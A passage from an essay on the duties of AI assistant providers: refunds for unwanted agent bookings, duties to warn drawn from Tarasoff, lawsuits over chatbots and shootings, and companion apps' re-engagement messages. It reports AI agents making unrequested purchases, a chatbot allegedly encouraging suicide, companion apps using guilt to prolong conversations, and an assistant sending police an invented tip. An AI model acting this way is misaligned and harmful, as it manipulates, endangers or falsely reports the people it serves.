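Providers can fairly object that people would claim refunds for bookings they had wanted at the time. If the gala were announced only after Nadia had agreed to the trip, she would have a £400 incentive to deny agreeing. The provider can defend itself with its records, which are more complete than hers. A more serious worry is that it would protect itself by asking her to approve everything until she stopped reading the prompts. A refund rule would therefore have to disregard approvals that the provider obtained with unclear or excessive prompts. The rule also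 wouldn't help much with an agent that someone runs on their own computer using free software, because there may be no company able to pay.

The argument for holding the user responsible is stronger in other cases. Only Nadia knew about the gala, she benefits when the assistant chooses well, and she can change its settings. If she had told it to book any family holiday under £500 and then forgotten the instruction, she should bear the loss. But this argument depends on her permission, so it doesn't justify terms that make her responsible for everything the assistant does.

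A sensible rule would require the provider to refund a purchase the user denies requesting, unless it can show that the user asked for it, knowingly approved it or clearly permitted that kind of purchase. Owen would keep his money either way. The provider should bear the burden of proof because it keeps the records and Nadia can hardly prove that she never asked for something.

Insurance would help most when a victim needs money before anyone has established fault, as with car accidents. But car accidents mostly happen independently, whereas one faulty update could affect every user of an agent at once. If it led the agents of 1 per cent of ten million users to each make an unwanted £400 booking, the losses would come to £40 million. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes insurers' concern about AI failures that cause large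 losses across many policyholders. Insurers could limit their exposure by capping the cover or charging more for agents that can spend without approval, which would also give providers a reason to restrict such spending. Insuring a £400 cottage booking would add paperwork to a refund that the provider could pay itself. Insurance makes more sense for burst pipes and injuries, where a single claim could ruin a small developer and leave the victim uncompensated.

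## Duties to speak up and duties to leave people alone

Nadia's assistant can also harm her by keeping quiet. Suppose the manager of her building emails residents that engineers have found a gas leak and everyone should stay out until six. The assistant reads the email and files it with other circulars without telling her. Nadia goes home at noon, and an explosion puts her in hospital.

The maker of an ordinary search tool could say that Nadia never searched for gas leaks. The provider of an assistant that can message her at any moment doesn't have that excuse, which suggests an argument:

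1. The assistant had information that someone was in danger.
2. It could have told a person who was able to prevent the harm.
3. It stayed silent, and the harm followed.
4. So whoever answers for the assistant must answer for the harm.

### When silence is a wrong

Philosophers disagree about whether letting a harm happen is as bad as causing it. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in his bath. The other comes in planning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first.

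He was probably right about these two men, but both wanted the boy dead, and saving him would have taken no effort. Most omissions are different. If being able to prevent a harm were enough to make someone responsible for it, Nadia would be to blame for every death her savings could have prevented.

A person's duty to speak up can depend on their role. A neighbour who saw the gas notice and said nothing did less wrong than a caretaker whose job was to pass it on. If the provider offered to watch Nadia's inbox for anything urgent, and she stopped reading circulars as a result, the provider is like the caretaker, because its offer removed a protection she used to have. If it only offered to find meetings, she had less reason to expect a warning.

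American courts also look for a relationship before imposing a duty to speak up. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her that October.

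The court started from the traditional rule that people have no general duty to control someone else or to warn those he endangers. It made an exception for anyone in a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, and held that a therapist's relationship with a patient was enough. A therapist who concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, or should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning her, telling the police or doing something else. The court decided only that Tarasoff's parents could sue on this basis, not that the therapists had been negligent.

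The court dismissed the claim against the police. The officers had also heard about the threat and could have phoned the family, but they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. So in law the four-step argument needs a further premise about relationships. That premise is easy to support in Nadia's case, because she is both the provider's user and the person in danger. It is much harder to support when the user is the one who may hurt somebody.

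### The lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the secondary school. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and that the company had closed it without telling the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

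Survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's reviewers judged the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian police, but that executives overruled them. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for a referral and denies that public relations influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

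In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the suits. It argued, among other things, that the duty to protect third parties doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The lack of a licence may not settle the matter, since the *Tarasoff* court extended older cases about doctors who had failed to warn a patient's family of a contagious disease. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if it stressed that a therapist meets and treats the patient, while a reviewer reads part of a log written by a stranger.

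OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It points out that none of the attacker's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three starting in November 2025. These points make it hard to see how OpenAI could have warned the victims. They are a weaker answer to the complaint that the company should have told the police, who could have investigated the threat without knowing the target.

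Nobody can be sure that a call would have prevented the attack. In Poddar's case the police did hear about the threat, spoke to him and let him go.

The judge hasn't yet decided whether the suits can go ahead. OpenAI wants them heard in British Columbia, and she is due to consider that request on 17 December. On 3 December she ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

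At least some people at OpenAI had read the flagged conversations, but providers often know less. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father says that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, the son's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it.

Whether 38 flags amount to knowledge depends on which opinion in *Tarasoff* one accepts. The majority would hold therapists responsible for dangers they should have recognised. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had predicted the killing. He rejected the wider rule because he thought psychiatric predictions of violence were too unreliable to set a standard. If courts applied his view to providers, a family would need to show that someone at the company had actually recognised the danger, and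 a company could protect itself by never looking at its flags. Lior sees the same incentive in an overbroad duty, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance.

In a third group of cases, the plaintiffs say the system never raised an alarm. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, say ChatGPT neither flagged nor escalated the gunman's conversations about mass shootings and about when the student union was busiest (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources. It also argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims (Mathur-Ashton,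 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

The complaint about what ChatGPT told the gunman is separate from the complaint about its silence, and doesn't depend on a duty to warn. The same is true of the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, while OpenAI blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If the parents are right, the main wrong was something the chatbot did. Courts could therefore find for these families without deciding whether a provider must ever contact anyone.

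### Whom providers now contact

OpenAI has different procedures for danger to others and danger to the user. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles danger to others. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Staff can make a referral even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time.

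When a user talks about suicide, OpenAI's policy has been to offer support and helpline numbers, without automatically telling the police, out of respect for the user's privacy (CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* summarises an early version). Since May 2026, adults have also been able to name a "trusted contact". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

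1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
3. A small team reviews the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers are worried, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

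ChatGPT's feature for alerting a contact in a crisis addresses most privacy objections, because the user chooses the contact, is told before the alert is sent and can withdraw at any time. But it doesn't help people who haven't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither its reporter nor a colleague who opened a new account had ever seen the feature mentioned. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, the chatbot first suggested that they might be thinking of another app.

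The suicide-prevention researcher Holly Wilcox recommends offering the feature to everyone at sign-up, which would fix part of this. A harder problem is that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, as the psychologist Jennifer Lockman describes. They may therefore be the least likely to nominate anyone.

Providers rely less on the user's choice when the user is a teenager. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their child's if its software and reviewers detect acute distress. It also reports that Meta announced in February that Instagram would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly search for suicide. Alerting parents is easier to justify for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old whose distress is about the parents.

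### The case for leaving people alone

A duty to report users leads to more false reports as the number of users grows. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and that its software flags 90 of those 100 but also one in every 10,000 of the other users. It will then flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flagged user in 100 is dangerous. If human reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent users and none of the dangerous ones, the police will receive about 190 names, more than half of which belong to innocent people.

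A false report can bring armed officers to the door of a novelist or a teenager repeating a violent joke, and that person may have no idea why. The invented tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police at least didn't accuse a named user.

The *Tarasoff* court heard a similar objection from psychiatrists, who said their predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. It replied that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved. That is persuasive for a therapist who has met the patient and may give a handful of warnings in a career, but less so for a company that reads millions of strangers' messages, because its warnings depend on watching everyone. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to monitor people and let governments collect what they find.

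Surveillance may also defeat its purpose. People confide in a chatbot partly because nobody seems to be listening, and someone who fears a visit from the police may stop mentioning suicide to it. The court saw this danger in therapy and wrote that therapists shouldn't routinely reveal threats, few of which patients carry out, and that any necessary disclosure should be discreet.

Lior argues instead that a duty to warn should be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because the companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe their patients. She is right that the law presents fewer obstacles. In the Tumbler Ridge ruling, the judge found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the federal act protecting electronic communications applied to ChatGPT. But weak legal protection doesn't make the conversations less private to the people having them, and it could equally be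 a reason to strengthen the protection before imposing a duty to warn.

OpenAI's leadership has compared conversations with AI to confidential conversations with a therapist, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), but the company's lawyers now say it shouldn't have a therapist's duties. The two positions are consistent if the first describes what the law should become and the second describes current law. Still, a company that wants a therapist's legal privilege should expect the exception for serious danger to come with it.

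None of these objections applies to the gas leak. Telling Nadia about an email addressed to her reveals nothing to anyone else, and a false alarm would take only a moment of her time. Privacy is a much stronger reason not to speak about a user than not to speak to one. Even if Nadia's sister wrote that she couldn't go on, the assistant could make sure Nadia saw the message and let Nadia decide whom to call.

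### Messages that bring people back

Speaking to a user is harmless only if the system has a good reason to. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, also message users first, and their providers earn more when users return.

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on documents from a contractor that was helping to train Meta's customisable chatbots to follow up on earlier conversations. According to the documents, the purpose was to improve re-engagement and user retention. In one sample message, a bot with a film music persona asked whether the user had discovered any new soundtracks. Meta said that a bot would follow up only within 14 days of a conversation and only if the user had sent it at least five messages, and that it would not try again if the user ignored the first follow-up.

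Those limits reduce the nuisance, but the bot can stay within them without checking whether the user needs anything. Someone who sends five messages about a film score has shown an interest in film music but may not want to hear from the bot next week.

Emotional messages can do more damage. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius and colleagues, 2022) studied posts by users of the companion app Replika and found that some felt obliged to look after what they saw as the chatbot's needs. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, and found that more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people talking for much longer, but out of curiosity and anger more than enjoyment, so a provider that measured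 only conversation length would have counted them as a success.

Under Horvitz's rule, a message serves the provider if the system would not send it without counting the provider's gain. In the earlier example, asking Nadia about an invitation gains 0.4 or loses 0.2, so the threshold for asking is 0.33. If the provider adds 0.1 to the value of every message because messages bring her back to the app, the gain rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.1, and the threshold drops to 0.17. If the provider adds 0.2, the threshold is zero and the assistant will ask about everything.

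Nadia can't see the provider's figures, but she can look for signs of whether a message serves her or the provider. "Gas leak, stay out until six" tells her what she needs on a locked screen, whereas "There's news about your building" makes her open the app to find out. A message prompted by an email from her building manager is also more likely to serve her than one prompted by three days without opening the app. The best evidence is how the company chooses its wording internally. If it tests two versions of a message and keeps the one that produces more visits, then even a kindly worded message is written for the company's benefit.

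These signs can mislead, because people sometimes want a system to bring them back. A nightly reminder from a language app serves the goal of a learner who asked for it. Contact with no practical content can be valuable too. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (2001) describes a trial in which staff sent short, friendly letters to people who had refused further care after a suicidal or depressive crisis. Fewer of them killed themselves in the first two years than in a group that received no letters, although later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. The staff asked for nothing in return, whereas a companion app that sends "I miss you" is prompting the user to come back.

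Current rules on companion chatbots barely address this problem. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for signs of suicidal thinking and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

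Both laws create duties to speak, and the break reminder requires companies to interrupt people using their products. But SB 243 requires operators only to give the user a referral, not to call anyone else. It also doesn't stop a chatbot from writing first to win someone back. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. The law excludes software used only for purposes such as productivity or customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover Nadia's assistant.

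### What a rule for starting contact would have to specify

A rule has to begin with who receives the message, because that largely determines what can go wrong:

| Who hears | When | Check before sending | What the message contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user would probably want to know, leaving the provider's gain out of account | None beyond the system's own estimate | Everything needed to act on it |
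| A contact the user chose | Serious danger to the user | A trained person, with notice to the user | The general reason |
| The police or an intended victim | Credible and serious danger to someone else | Trained people with a written standard | What they need to prevent the harm |

The hardest word to define is "imminent", which is in OpenAI's policy but not in *Tarasoff*'s test of serious danger. Poddar killed his victim about two months after telling his psychologist he intended to, and the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI closed the account. A rule that covered only the next few days would have required silence both times. Without any time limit, staff would have to report many more people who would never hurt anyone. As a compromise, a provider could have a specialist reassess a credible threat after a few weeks. Only closing the account makes that impossible, since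 the user can continue elsewhere.

The rule should also say what the provider has promised to look for. Nadia can't fairly complain that an assistant sold for booking meetings missed a warning sign in her sister's emails, but she can if the provider advertised that it would flag anything urgent. Once the software has flagged something, the provider should have to deal with it within a set time, so that it gains nothing by leaving flags unread.

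Mistakes need a remedy as well. OpenAI lets people appeal bans. Someone whom a provider wrongly reports to the police has more at stake than someone who is banned. The provider should tell them about the report afterwards, unless doing so would put somebody in danger, and let them correct it.

Finally, the provider should have to publish how often it contacts people and how often it was wrong. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A high number could mean that a system helped many people or bothered many who were fine, so the count is of little use unless someone checks a sample of the alerts. Checking a sample of conversations that raised no alert would be just as important, because otherwise nobody would learn about the warnings a system failed to give.
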